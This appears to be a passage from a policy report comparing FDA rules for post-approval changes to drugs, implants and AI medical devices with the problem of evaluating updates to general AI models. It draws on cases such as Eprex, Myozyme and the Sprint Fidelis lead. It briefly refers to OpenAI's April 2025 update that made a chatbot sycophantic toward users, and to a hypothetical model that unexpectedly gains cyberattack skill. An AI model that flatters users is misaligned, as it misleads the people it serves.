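SUPAC gives much less guidance when a company makes several changes at once or in quick succession, and refers the company to the FDA's reviewers. A list of limits for individual changes could also have missed OpenAI's sycophancy problem, because it would not cover the combined effect of several changes.

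In March 2026 the FDA asked companies whether it should revise SUPAC, most of which it has not updated since the 1990s. The agency still supports the basic approach. It argues that fewer changes now need approval, which reduces delays, saves companies money and lets reviewers concentrate on the riskiest changes. It gives no figures for the savings and does not say how often a change below one of the limits later caused problems.

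### Comparing drugs that living cells make

SUPAC's numbers work partly because chemists can establish exactly what is in a tablet. That is harder for a protein grown in living cells. The molecules are large, they vary within a single batch, and a small change in the process can alter their shape or introduce impurities. FDA's *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005) therefore sets no numerical limits. It is the US edition of a guideline from ICH, a body in which drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards. A company that follows it works roughly like this:

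1. It considers everything the change might affect, including later stages of production, and decides in advance what results would count as highly similar.
2. It chooses tests that could detect those effects. For an important property it may need two methods that work on different principles, and if no existing test would detect an expected change, it may have to develop one.
3. It makes the drug by the new process and compares it with the old version. The tests cover the protein's structure, its biological activity, its purity and how it breaks down in storage.
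4. It looks back over earlier batches to see whether a series of changes has caused the drug to drift.
5. If the laboratory results leave a real doubt about safety or effectiveness, it tests the drug in animals or people.

Two versions can be comparable without being identical. The company has to show that they are highly similar, and that it knows enough about the drug to be confident that any remaining differences are harmless. Under Q5E, if the versions look alike but the tests are too crude to reveal a difference that could matter, the company should consider better laboratory tests or studies in animals or people. If the tests reveal a difference whose effect on patients nobody can predict, more laboratory work is unlikely to help, so the company should consider going straight to animal or human studies. If the versions are plainly different, they are not comparable, and Q5E offers no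 further guidance.

The FDA also warns companies not to rely on the routine tests that each batch must pass before sale. Those tests are meant to check that production is running normally, not to reveal everything a new process might do to the protein. Even a passing result can indicate a problem if it falls outside the usual range for earlier batches.

An improved drug may also not be comparable to the earlier version. If a new process makes the drug significantly more effective, the old evidence may no longer apply, and the company should consult the regulator. AI developers usually update a model to make it more capable, so the same reasoning would apply to many of their releases.

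The FDA restated these principles in *Postapproval Manufacturing Changes to Biosimilar and Interchangeable Biosimilar Products* (October 2026). Biosimilars are close copies of existing biological drugs. The agency wants companies to test old and new batches side by side, along with a well-studied reference sample kept for the purpose. A company that compares new results with only some of its historical data must justify the selection. If it has changed a test since the drug's approval, it must show how results from the old and new versions relate. AI evaluators would need to do the same after replacing an automated judge.

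### Agreeing on the tests in advance

A company that expects to make a change can ask the FDA beforehand to approve a testing plan, called a comparability protocol. According to FDA's *Comparability Protocols for Postapproval Changes to the Chemistry, Manufacturing, and Controls Information* (2022), the plan should describe the proposed change, its risks, the tests the company will run and the results that will count as success. The FDA reviews the plan either with the original application or as a supplement that needs prior approval.

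Approval of the plan usually lets the company use a less strict route for the later change. A change that would have needed prior approval may need only 30 days' notice or notice at distribution, and one that would have needed notice may go into the annual report. This applies only if the changed drug meets every criterion in the plan. If it misses one, the company must not sell it and has to revise the plan or use the normal route.

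When the company is ready to make a change, it must also check that its original risk assessment still holds. If a factory has serious faults, the company can lose the faster route until it corrects them. If it will use a plan repeatedly, it must guard against drift from the combined effect of many changes.

The FDA won't approve a vague plan "to modify the manufacturing process". It generally advises against protocols for changes that would need a study in patients, and for products so complex that no tests chosen in advance could establish a change's effects. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that the second restriction would be a serious obstacle for AI. The FDA does approve similar plans for AI medical devices, but these have much narrower jobs than a chatbot.

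The later international guideline, ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management Q12* (2019), covers which details of production a company has to report at all when it changes them. It calls these details established conditions, the legally binding parts of an application that are necessary to assure the drug's quality. The company proposes the list and the route for changing each item, and the regulator decides whether to accept them. Everything else in the application is supporting information, which the company can change under its own quality system, subject to inspection.

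Suppose one production step has five settings, such as temperature and mixing speed. FDA's *ICH Q12* (2021), a draft on how to apply the guideline in the United States, gives the example of a company that lists three of five settings as established conditions. The company has to explain why it chose those three and left out the other two. Under Q12, a setting belongs on the list unless the company can reasonably rule out an effect on quality. A company can therefore justify a short list if it understands its process well, but otherwise has to report almost everything. Some companies with very good monitoring can commit mainly to results, such as the purity of the output, and adjust the settings as they go.

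AI developers are mostly in the weaker position, because they can't reliably predict what fine-tuning will do. By Q12's reasoning, a developer would have to list the training data, the system prompt, the tools and much else, and keep each item on the list until it could show that changing it was harmless. Even for drugs, this idea has taken a long time to settle, and the FDA's guidance on applying Q12 was still a draft in October 2026.

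### Eprex: a harm too rare for the laboratory

Eprex is a brand of epoetin alfa, a manufactured version of the hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States, largely for people with kidney disease. Until 1998 it contained albumin, a protein from human blood that kept it stable. European regulators worried that human blood products might transmit the human form of mad cow disease, so at their request the company replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80 and glycine.

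Some patients then developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and their own hormone. Their bone marrow almost stopped producing red blood cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they depended on transfusions. Doctors had seen only a handful of such cases in the previous decade. In February 2002, more than three years after the change, Casadevall and colleagues described 13 patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At the end of that year, European regulators told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of patients with kidney disease.

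In the same journal in 2004, Bennett and colleagues counted 175 cases among Eprex patients since the start of 1998. They estimated 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient treated for one year) with the new formula and 6 with the old one. The rate was 0.2 for Epogen, the American brand of the same drug, which still contained albumin.

No realistic trial would have found this. At 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, researchers would have had to follow about 16,600 patients for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. To distinguish a rate of 18 from a rate of 6 with reasonable confidence, they would have needed more than 100,000 patient-years on each formula. Doctors noticed the problem as early as they did because the condition was normally so rare that a few cases stood out.

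Scientists still disagree about the cause. Researchers at Johnson & Johnson argued that polysorbate 80 drew chemicals out of the rubber stoppers in the company's prefilled syringes, and that these chemicals provoked the immune system. Others suspected that polysorbate 80 formed tiny clusters with the hormone, or that poor refrigeration made the protein clump together. The company introduced coated stoppers, and doctors switched many patients to injections into a vein and took more care over storage. Bennett and colleagues reported that the rate fell by 83% after the changes in storage, handling and injection. Because the remedies overlapped, we can't tell from this fall which of them worked.

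A stricter tier would not have helped. American rules today already require prior approval for a new formula of a biological drug, and European regulators had themselves asked for the change. Q5E, which ICH adopted six years after the reformulation, tells companies to consider immune reactions and notes that injection under the skin may provoke them more often. That could lead a company to watch the right patients after a change, but the harm would still be too rare to appear in a small study.

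AI companies have an advantage because they can monitor far more users than drug companies can, and much sooner. OpenAI recognised its sycophancy problem within days, but that problem was widespread and visible in ordinary conversations. If a model with ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 seriously harmed people at the Eprex rate of 18 per 100,000 a year, it would harm 90,000 people a year. A test of a few thousand prompts would probably miss the problem, and OpenAI might miss it too unless those people reported what had happened and someone connected their cases with the update.

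### Myozyme: a difference of uncertain importance

Laboratory comparison did detect a change in Myozyme, a treatment for Pompe disease. People with this inherited disease lack an enzyme that breaks down stored sugar, and their muscles gradually fail. Without treatment, babies with the severe form usually die within a year or so. In 2006, Genzyme won FDA approval for Myozyme, a replacement enzyme made in 160-litre tanks. Those tanks could not produce enough for all the adults who also needed the drug, so Genzyme moved to 2,000-litre tanks.

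The new tanks were 12.5 times as large, slightly above SUPAC's threshold for tablets. A tablet maker scaling up by that much would have filed a supplement, measured how fast the tablets dissolved and begun selling them. The FDA compared Myozyme from the two sizes of tank and found differences in the protein's sugar chains, which can affect how well muscle cells absorb it. In 2008 the agency decided that the enzyme from the larger tanks was a different product and needed a separate application. European regulators accepted the same increase in scale as a change to the existing drug.

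The laboratory tests could show that the enzymes differed, but not whether the difference would affect patients. Genzyme supported its new application with a trial in 90 older children and adults. After 18 months, those who received the enzyme could walk about 28 metres further in six minutes, relative to those on a placebo. This was good evidence that the drug worked, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the manufacturing change, because nobody in the trial received the enzyme from the smaller tanks. Q5E recommends comparing the old and new versions directly where appropriate, but this is difficult with a disease this rare.

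In May 2010 the FDA approved the larger-scale drug under the name Lumizyme, only for patients aged eight or over with the slower form of the disease. Four years later, after reviewing new information, it concluded that Lumizyme and Myozyme were chemically and biochemically comparable and removed the age limit. The FDA did not have that information in 2008, so its first decision may have been reasonable. European patients had been using the larger-scale enzyme for years by then, and their regulators had seen no reason to withdraw it.

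American patients waited about two years for Lumizyme, whereas the FDA now aims for four months when a manufacturing change needs prior approval. Manufacturing faults at a Genzyme plant caused part of the two-year wait. Genzyme supplied many adults for free through a temporary programme, but Lumizyme treats a disease that steadily destroys muscle, so any gap in supply can do permanent damage.

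## Heart implants: design changes approved as supplements

In 2008 the FDA treated Myozyme from a larger tank as a new product, but it has usually treated redesigned heart implants as versions of old ones. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices via original and supplement premarket approval pathways* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) found that from 1979 to 2012 the agency approved 77 pacemakers, defibrillators and similar devices as new products, and approved 5,829 supplements to existing approvals. One supplement covered the Sprint Fidelis, a thin lead, or insulated wire, that connects a defibrillator to the heart. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of these leads by October 2007, when Medtronic stopped selling them because too many were breaking.

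### The evidence each kind of change needs

To sell a new high-risk device in the United States, a company applies for premarket approval and submits results from patients. After approval, most changes that affect safety or effectiveness need a supplement. The FDA sorts drug changes by their potential for harm, but its *Modifications to Devices Subject to Premarket Approval (PMA)* (2008) sorts device changes mainly by the data needed to show that the changed device is safe and effective.

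| Route | Typical change | Evidence | When the company may sell the changed device |
|---|---|---|---|
| New application | A redesign so different that the old data no longer apply | New laboratory tests and new patient data | After approval |
| Panel-track supplement | A new use or a new group of patients | Substantial new patient data, sometimes with a few laboratory tests | After approval, which may involve outside advisers |
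| 180-day supplement | A significant change in design, materials or software | Laboratory or animal tests, sometimes with a small study in patients | After approval |
| Real-time supplement | A minor change in design or software | Laboratory tests by an accepted method, within one scientific discipline | After approval, with a joint review at a meeting or similar |
| Special supplement | A stronger warning or an extra quality check | An explanation of how the change improves safety | Once the FDA acknowledges the supplement |
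| 30-day notice | A new manufacturing method | Tests of the new method | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects |
| Annual report | A change with no effect on safety or effectiveness | None in advance | At once |

A company may need new patient data even when the device has not changed. One maker had approval for a heart pump to support patients for the weeks or months they waited for a transplant. To offer the same pump for permanent use in people who could not have a transplant, the maker had to run new clinical studies and repeat its reliability test under the new conditions. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a developer lets an unchanged model work for much longer on each task.

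The FDA's examples also show how much depends on judgement. One company added a steroid to the tip of a pacing lead, which reduced the energy needed to pace the heart. The FDA required a new application because the old data could not show that the new lead was safe and effective. Another company made a heart pump's lead thinner and more flexible, and the FDA accepted a 180-day supplement with only mechanical tests, such as pulling, bending and twisting. It published this example in December 2008, 14 months after the Sprint Fidelis recall. Mechanical tests may well have been enough for the pump's lead, which does a different job, but the FDA evidently did not conclude from the recall that every thinner lead needs a trial.

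A design change needs review even when it is meant to improve safety. For example, a company that redesigns an implant to hold it more securely in the chest can't use the special route. The FDA also checks whether a company has chosen a route with too little review. When the maker of an artificial eye lens gave 30 days' notice of a new supplier, it left out some of the tests needed to qualify the material, so the FDA converted the notice to a supplement with a 135-day review.

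Device makers asked the FDA for a detailed flowchart and definitions of terms such as "significant change". The FDA replied that high-risk devices were too complex and varied for either, and offered more examples instead. The device rules contain nothing as simple as the tenfold limit on batch size for tablets.

### The rule for moderate-risk devices

Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a lighter process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker must file again before selling a changed version if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in intended use.

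The manufacturer first decides whether to file. If it decides not to, it records its reasons and can go ahead. FDA Law Blog's *Warning Letters* (2025) points out that a company can get into trouble if the FDA later finds those reasons inadequate. The agency admits that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently.

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017) limits this discretion. A company that intends a significant improvement will probably have to file, because an improvement also counts as an effect. For other changes, it has to look for unintended consequences, such as a material weakened by a new sterilisation method. If this assessment shows that the change could have a significant effect, the company must file even if the device passes all routine tests. If the company decides not to file, an unexpected test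 result can overturn that decision.

For AI, a rule like this would separate the decision to re-evaluate from the developer's own test results. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well on the company's standard tests. Under such a rule, OpenAI would still have had to consider how the new thumbs-up signal could affect the model's behaviour when deciding whether to re-evaluate.

### How much new evidence the FDA received

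Of the supplements that Rome and colleagues counted, 37% changed a device's design. That is roughly 2,150 redesigns, compared with 77 original approvals. The median original approval had 50 supplements, and companies kept their approvals active through successive supplements for a median of 15 years.

The researchers also looked at 180-day supplements, the usual route for significant design changes, from 2010 to 2012, and found new patient data in 15 of 64 (23%). The 180-day route is meant for devices to which the old patient data still apply, so this figure doesn't show that the FDA was careless. But it means that doctors usually had no trial of the version they were implanting.

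Panel-track supplements always require patient data, but they are rare. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) covers 373 devices of all kinds that the FDA approved from 2008 to 2019. Only 132 of the devices' 10,776 supplements, or 1.2%, were panel-track.

Even these supplements often relied on weak studies. In a 2017 *JAMA* paper, Zheng, Dhruva and Redberg examined the 83 studies behind 78 panel-track supplements that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2015. According to The Hospitalist's *Overhaul needed to balance safety and access*, 98% of the changes were supported by just one study each. Only 45% of the studies assigned patients to treatments at random, and 30% were blinded, meaning that patients or researchers did not know who had received which treatment. Blinding is often impractical with an implant, so the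 low rate of blinding is less concerning than it would be for a drug.

Some other faults are harder to excuse. One study in 12 did not specify the outcome it was measuring, and a single study left 91% of its patients out of the analysis, as The Rheumatologist reported. Redberg said that the standard of evidence was lower for devices and their modifications than for drugs. A regulator that requires new tests after an AI update would therefore also have to set standards for those tests.

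### Sprint Fidelis and Riata

Medtronic sold the Sprint Fidelis, a defibrillator lead, under an approval from the mid-1990s that had more than 80 supplements by 2012. The FDA approved the lead as a 180-day supplement, a route that usually requires no trial in patients. NEJM's *ICD Lead Recall Frightens Patients, Physicians Alike* (2007) dates its launch to March 2005, but according to other accounts, doctors were implanting it in 2004. Doctors liked its small diameter, and it soon became Medtronic's best-selling defibrillator lead.

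If a lead fractures in a wire that senses the heartbeat, the defibrillator may misread the signal and give the patient repeated, needless shocks. About 90% of the confirmed fractures were in the wires used for sensing and pacing. The rest were in the high-voltage wires, where a break can prevent the device from delivering a shock the patient needs.

The first warning came in March 2007, about two years after the launch. Doctors were not yet reporting more failures with the Fidelis than with other leads, but it was breaking in an unusual place, near its far end. Medtronic notified the FDA and wrote to doctors that month. Robert Hauser, a Minneapolis cardiologist, and colleagues searched the FDA's database of reported problems and found 679 Fidelis leads in it. According to *Medtronic Sprint Fidelis Defibrillator Lead Failure*, an account by the law firm Saunders Lawyers, they advised doctors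 to limit their use of the lead until the cause was found and corrected. By July, a local newspaper was reporting that most leading cardiologists in the area had stopped using it.

Medtronic kept selling the lead until 15 October 2007. Its letter to doctors that day, *Urgent Medical Device Information*, reported 665 confirmed fractures among returned leads and five deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor. By then, doctors had implanted 172,000 of the leads in the United States alone.

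Those numbers understate how often the leads fracture, because many were recent implants with little time to break and doctors don't return every broken lead. They give a rate of 0.25% (665 of 268,000), and Patient Care Online's *Faulty ICD Leads Spur Move by Medtronic to Stop Selling Devices* quotes the head of the FDA's device centre as putting it below 1%. When Medtronic followed leads over time, it estimated that only 97.7% were still working after 30 months. A doctor's blog post, *Medtronic to Pull Its Most Popular Defibrillator Lead* (Dr. Wes, 2007), gives 99.1% for the thicker Sprint Quattro. If both figures cover the same period, the thinner lead failed about two and a half times as often.

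The same mistake is easy to make with an AI update. Dividing early complaints by the number of people who have received the update gives a low rate, partly because most of them have hardly used it.

The leads were still in patients after sales stopped. Medtronic did not expect most patients to need surgery to take them out, and advised doctors to set the defibrillators to monitor more closely for fractures. Similarly, if a developer stopped offering a model's weights for download, people who had already downloaded them would still have their copies.

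The FDA gave St. Jude Medical's Riata lead an even lighter review, approving it as a real-time supplement, the route for minor changes, which requires no patient data. The original approval also dated from the mid-1990s and had at least 80 supplements by 2012. Wires inside the Riata could wear through the insulation around them, and St. Jude recalled it in 2011. According to Dubin and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of patients worldwide had received one of the two leads, and several deaths were linked to them.

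### Would a trial have found the fault?

Rome and colleagues wrote that supplements offer "efficient and inexpensive" review of smaller changes, as The BMJ reported, and so let patients benefit from gradual improvements. They did not conclude that the FDA should abolish supplements. Some changes approved this way fix dangerous faults. One maker used a real-time supplement to correct a battery failure in the portable unit that drives a heart pump. A long trial would have left patients relying on the faulty version.

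Trials before approval can also miss failures like those of the Fidelis. Medtronic tested a newer defibrillator lead, the OmniaSecure, in 657 patients. Innolitics' *OmniaSecure™ MRI SureScan™ Lead Model 3930M* reports that 97.1% had no major complication from the lead in the first six months. If Medtronic had run a trial of that size for the Fidelis, and leads failed at a steady rate, about three of the 657 Fidelis leads would have failed in six months, compared with about one if the patients had received the Quattro. Nobody could have told that difference from chance, especially if some 19 patients had other complications.

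A larger trial could have detected the difference between 97.7% and 99.1%, but to have an 80% chance of doing so, researchers would have needed to follow about 1,260 patients with each lead for 30 months. Such a trial would have been difficult but possible, unlike the one needed to detect the harm from Eprex. It would have taken about as long as the Fidelis was on sale, but roughly 1,260 people would have received the weaker lead instead of 268,000.

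It is hard to know in advance which redesigns need such a trial. Testing each of the roughly 2,150 design changes in just 657 patients would have required about 1.4 million volunteers. Most of those trials would have delayed harmless or useful changes.

Close monitoring after a limited release could have been a better compromise. Before the recall, Medtronic analysed data from 25,000 defibrillators on its remote monitoring network. If that many patients had had each lead from the start, and the failure rate had been steady, the difference between the leads would have been clear within about three months. It would probably have taken longer in practice, because wires that wear out tend to break later. AI developers can release an update to a small share of users much more easily than device makers can, but OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update shows that they also have to measure the right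 thing.

### Many small steps from the tested version

Rome and colleagues warned that "minor design changes may accumulate over time" and eventually produce a substantially different device (quoted in Healio, 2014). According to FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, a supplement needs to include only the information that supports the change. The device that results from dozens of supplements may never have been tested in a trial with patients, even if each decision was reasonable.

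The choice of baseline can make this worse. Suppose an AI model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and a regulator accepts any update that lowers the rate by no more than 5 percentage points. The developer releases five updates, each lowering it by 3 points. If evaluators compare each version with the one before, and their tests are large enough to be precise, all five updates pass and the final model refuses only 75%. If they compare each version with the original, the second update fails because the total fall has reached 6 points.

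For moderate-risk devices, the FDA uses a baseline between these two. A manufacturer compares each changed device with the version in its most recent 510(k) clearance, even if it has made several smaller changes since. It must file a new 510(k) once the combined effect of those changes could be significant. It must also assess simultaneous changes separately and together. But each clearance moves the baseline, so a device can still change a lot over several clearances.

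A fixed baseline can catch a gradual decline in something evaluators already measure, but not a new fault that nobody tests for, such as the sycophancy that appeared when OpenAI combined several changes. A ten-year-old pacemaker may also be a poor standard for a new one. The FDA's rules partly account for this, since a company may need a completely new application when a redesign amounts to a new generation of the device.

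The Sprint Fidelis is weaker evidence of gradual drift than it first appears. Hauser suspected that making the lead thinner had weakened it. If so, the main error was underestimating the risk of a single redesign, and comparing the Fidelis with an older baseline would not have helped without also testing how long it lasted in patients.

In a study by Dubin and colleagues, companies recalled 97 of 373 devices, and each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The 28% is a rough figure because the statistical model used the square root of each device's running total of supplements. The association also doesn't show that the changes caused the recalls. Doctors may use some devices more, which would give companies more reasons to change them and more chances to discover faults. Companies may also file more supplements when they are trying to fix a faulty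 device.

The study found that the FDA handled 61% of design changes as real-time supplements, which are for minor changes, yet faulty design was the most common cause of recalls. It accounted for 29% of all recalls and more than half of the most serious ones. Some of those faults may have been in the original designs rather than in later changes, but the FDA's public records rarely allow researchers to tell. For example, in 2010 the agency approved a change to a part called the bend relief in the HeartMate II heart pump. Two years later the manufacturer recalled the pump because bend reliefs were coming loose, but the recall entry did not mention the earlier change.

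## AI medical devices: changes approved in advance

By January 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, according to Rad AI's *As Healthcare AI Changes On The Fly*. A pacemaker company redesigns a part now and then and asks the FDA to approve the result, but the maker of image-reading software could retrain it every few months as hospitals supply new scans, and each retraining could need its own application. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a set of future changes along with the device, in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Like a comparability protocol for a drug, the plan sets the tests in advance, and the company runs them itself and can release any update that passes.

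### Why the software needs retraining

An AI device can become less accurate without changing, when hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did much worse in a new hospital than earlier reports had suggested.

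Retraining can also make a model worse on X-rays from the centre where it was first trained. Wu and colleagues trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from three American medical centres, then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other centres. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a collapsed lung than to a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Fine-tuning raised the AUC at the new centre by 0.075 on average, but lowered it at the original centre by 0.176. In the worst case, the AUC of a model first trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital rose from 0.782 to 0.850 on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, but fell from 0.878 to 0.610 on those from Boston.

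The researchers fine-tuned the model on the new X-rays alone. A careful developer would mix in old ones, which might avoid losses this large. Still, a company that tested the retrained model just at the new hospital would have seen only improvement.

Few companies were retraining their devices. Wu and colleagues identified 416 AI devices in FDA records up to July 2023. Companies had reported updates to 101 of them and retraining on new data for six. Only three of those six reports gave any indication of how much data the company had used. New features were far more common, with 55 devices gaining a new task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist.

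The need for a new application probably discouraged some retraining, but it can't be the whole explanation, since new features needed applications too. Wu and colleagues suspect that companies earn more by advertising a new feature than by improving an old one. They also counted only updates that led to a new FDA decision, so they missed smaller changes that companies recorded internally.

### What the law allows

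The FDA proposed change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the main US law on drugs and devices (U.S. Code *§ 360e–4*). Under that section, a company can make changes that are consistent with its approved plan without filing a supplement for a high-risk device or a new 510(k) for a moderate-risk one.

The device must be safe and effective even if the company never makes the planned changes, so a company can't get approval for a weak device by promising that retraining will fix it. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the updates and require the company to give notice if the device doesn't work as the plan intended.

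Congress also requires a company filing a 510(k) to compare its device with the version of the earlier device that the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under a plan. This baseline therefore stays the same through any number of updates under a plan, and changes only when the FDA clears the updated device in a later application.

### The three parts of a plan

The guidance now in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It has the same title and three parts as the December 2024 edition, which describes the parts in detail.

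The first part describes the planned modifications. The FDA wants it to list a small number of specific changes and the effect each should have on performance. Typical changes are retraining on more scans of the same type, supporting another manufacturer's scanner, and improving results for a group of patients on whom the company previously had too little data. The company also states how often it will update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans in which the software updates itself, but it recommends that companies discuss them with the agency first.

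The modification protocol covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The company sets the pass marks in advance. Its test images must be separate from its training images and should generally come from different hospitals. The company compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If an update fails, the company records the failure and doesn't release the update. However, it may repeat the test if it concludes that the failure was unrelated to the plan. A company under pressure to release could easily abuse this exception.

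The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows why the combined effect matters, but the assessment helps only if someone anticipates the harmful combination.

The company keeps the test results for each update in its own records, and the FDA doesn't see them before the update goes out. When the company next files an application, it summarises the changes, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The safety of updates therefore depends almost entirely on how good the agreed tests are and whether the company runs them honestly. If the company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

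### Changes outside the plan

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the current guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help companies decide when a change still needs an application. The 2024 edition has these hypothetical examples, among others:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
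| Intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Use on phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
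| Software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

If a change isn't in the plan, the company follows the ordinary rules, under which a minor change may need only an internal record. If the change is in the plan but the company couldn't follow the protocol, as with the ventilator software, it will probably have to file an application. Changing the plan itself usually requires one too.

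The intensive-care monitor is the example closest to the problem with general-purpose AI. The company retrains the model to make it more sensitive and finds no improvement, but notices that the model can now predict trouble. The company wants to advertise this ability, so it has a strong reason to tell the FDA. A developer whose chatbot has unexpectedly become better at planning cyberattacks has much less reason to look for the change or report it.

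### A device retrained every quarter

A worked example with invented numbers shows how a plan operates. Suppose a company sells software that flags X-rays with a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. It retrains the model every quarter under these rules:

- **Test set.** The company uses the same 400 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,600 without every time. They come from hospitals that supply no training data, and the staff who retrain the model can't see them.
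- **Pass marks.** Sensitivity is the share of collapsed lungs that the software flags, and its whole 95% confidence interval must lie above 88%. Specificity is the share of the other X-rays that it correctly leaves alone, and its interval must lie above 87%.
- **Subgroups.** Sensitivity must not fall more than 5 percentage points below the original version's for either sex, any age group or any type of X-ray machine.
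- **Rollback.** If a released version misses more than 12% of a batch of 200 confirmed cases, the company restores the previous version.

| Version | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Sensitivity on portable machines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0% (89.3–94.7) | 90.0% (88.5–91.5) | 90% | Authorised with the plan |
| First quarter | 93.0% (90.5–95.5) | 91.0% (89.6–92.4) | 91% | Released |
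| Second quarter | 94.0% (91.7–96.3) | 86.0% (84.3–87.7) | 92% | Rejected |
| Third quarter | 93.5% (91.1–95.9) | 91.0% (89.6–92.4) | 80% | Rejected |
| Fourth quarter | 93.5% (91.1–95.9) | 91.5% (90.1–92.9) | 91% | Released, then rolled back |

The second-quarter version finds more collapsed lungs than any other, but it also raises 140 false alarms per 1,000 unaffected X-rays, up from 100. The third-quarter version finds more collapsed lungs overall than the original, with 294 of the 300 not photographed on portable machines, up from 278. But it finds only 80 of the 100 that were, down from 90. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the overall figure doesn't show that detection got worse for some of the sickest people.

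The fourth-quarter version passes every test but then misses 27 of 200 confirmed cases (13.5%), because it performs poorly on images from a new scanner that the test set did not include. The company restores the first-quarter version, its previous release, and checks whether that version does better on those images.

Under these rules, a good version could fail by chance, or a worse one could pass. With only 100 X-rays from portable machines, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 90% is about 6 points, wider than the 5-point limit. The rules also compare each version only with the original. If sensitivity had risen to 97%, an update that dropped it back to 92% in a single quarter would still pass. For this reason, the FDA also wants a comparison with the latest version.

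A fixed test set also gets less reliable each time the company uses it. Suppose the company trains 20 candidates in a quarter, each with a true sensitivity of 92%, and submits whichever scores best. If chance moved each score independently, with a standard error of 1.4 points, the winner would typically score about 94.5% without being any better than the rest. Real candidates share the same test images, so their scores would vary less, but the winning score would still tend to be too high. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this. A company could test only one candidate per quarter and tell its developers only whether it passed. The FDA also asks how newer data will replace old data as scanners and patients change, so the company must occasionally replace even a "fixed" set.

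The company that makes Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The company used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version did not perform unacceptably worse than the original for any subgroup.

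### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change control plan, including 15 in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. That is a fair start, since Congress had created the mechanism only two years earlier, but the figures don't show how many of the permitted changes were made.

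Outsiders may struggle to tell how companies use these plans. An update made under a plan needs no new application, so it would not show up in a count like the one by Wu and colleagues. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods, the pass marks and how users will learn of an update, but companies can leave out trade secrets.

Public summaries often omit even basic information about patients. Of the summaries for all 168 devices authorised in 2024, including devices without plans, 43.5% included the sex of the patients in the data and 15.5% included race or ethnicity. Without these details, a hospital can't judge whether the subgroup checks covered patients like its own.

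Other countries may soon follow the American approach. In 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### A petition to trust experienced companies

In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai, through the consultancy Rubrum Advising, asked the FDA for a much broader exemption covering four types of software that detect, diagnose or prioritise abnormalities on medical images. A company with one such product already cleared could have launched similar ones without filing a 510(k), as Radiology Business explained in *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. In return, it would have had to monitor its products more closely after release.

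The FDA opened the petition for comment on 29 December 2025. Supporters argued that a one-time review is poorly suited to software that changes often. Rad AI, which sells radiology software, wanted scrutiny to depend on whether an update changes the risk to patients, not on how often updates occur. Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) accepted that the petition raised legitimate problems but called the exemption "inadequate and potentially harmful".

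The FDA refused a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that one clearance doesn't show that a company will test its next product properly. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of image-reading software, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those companies already had a similar product on the market. This record is strong evidence against assuming that experienced companies can check their own work, although a hold doesn't mean that a device is dangerous.

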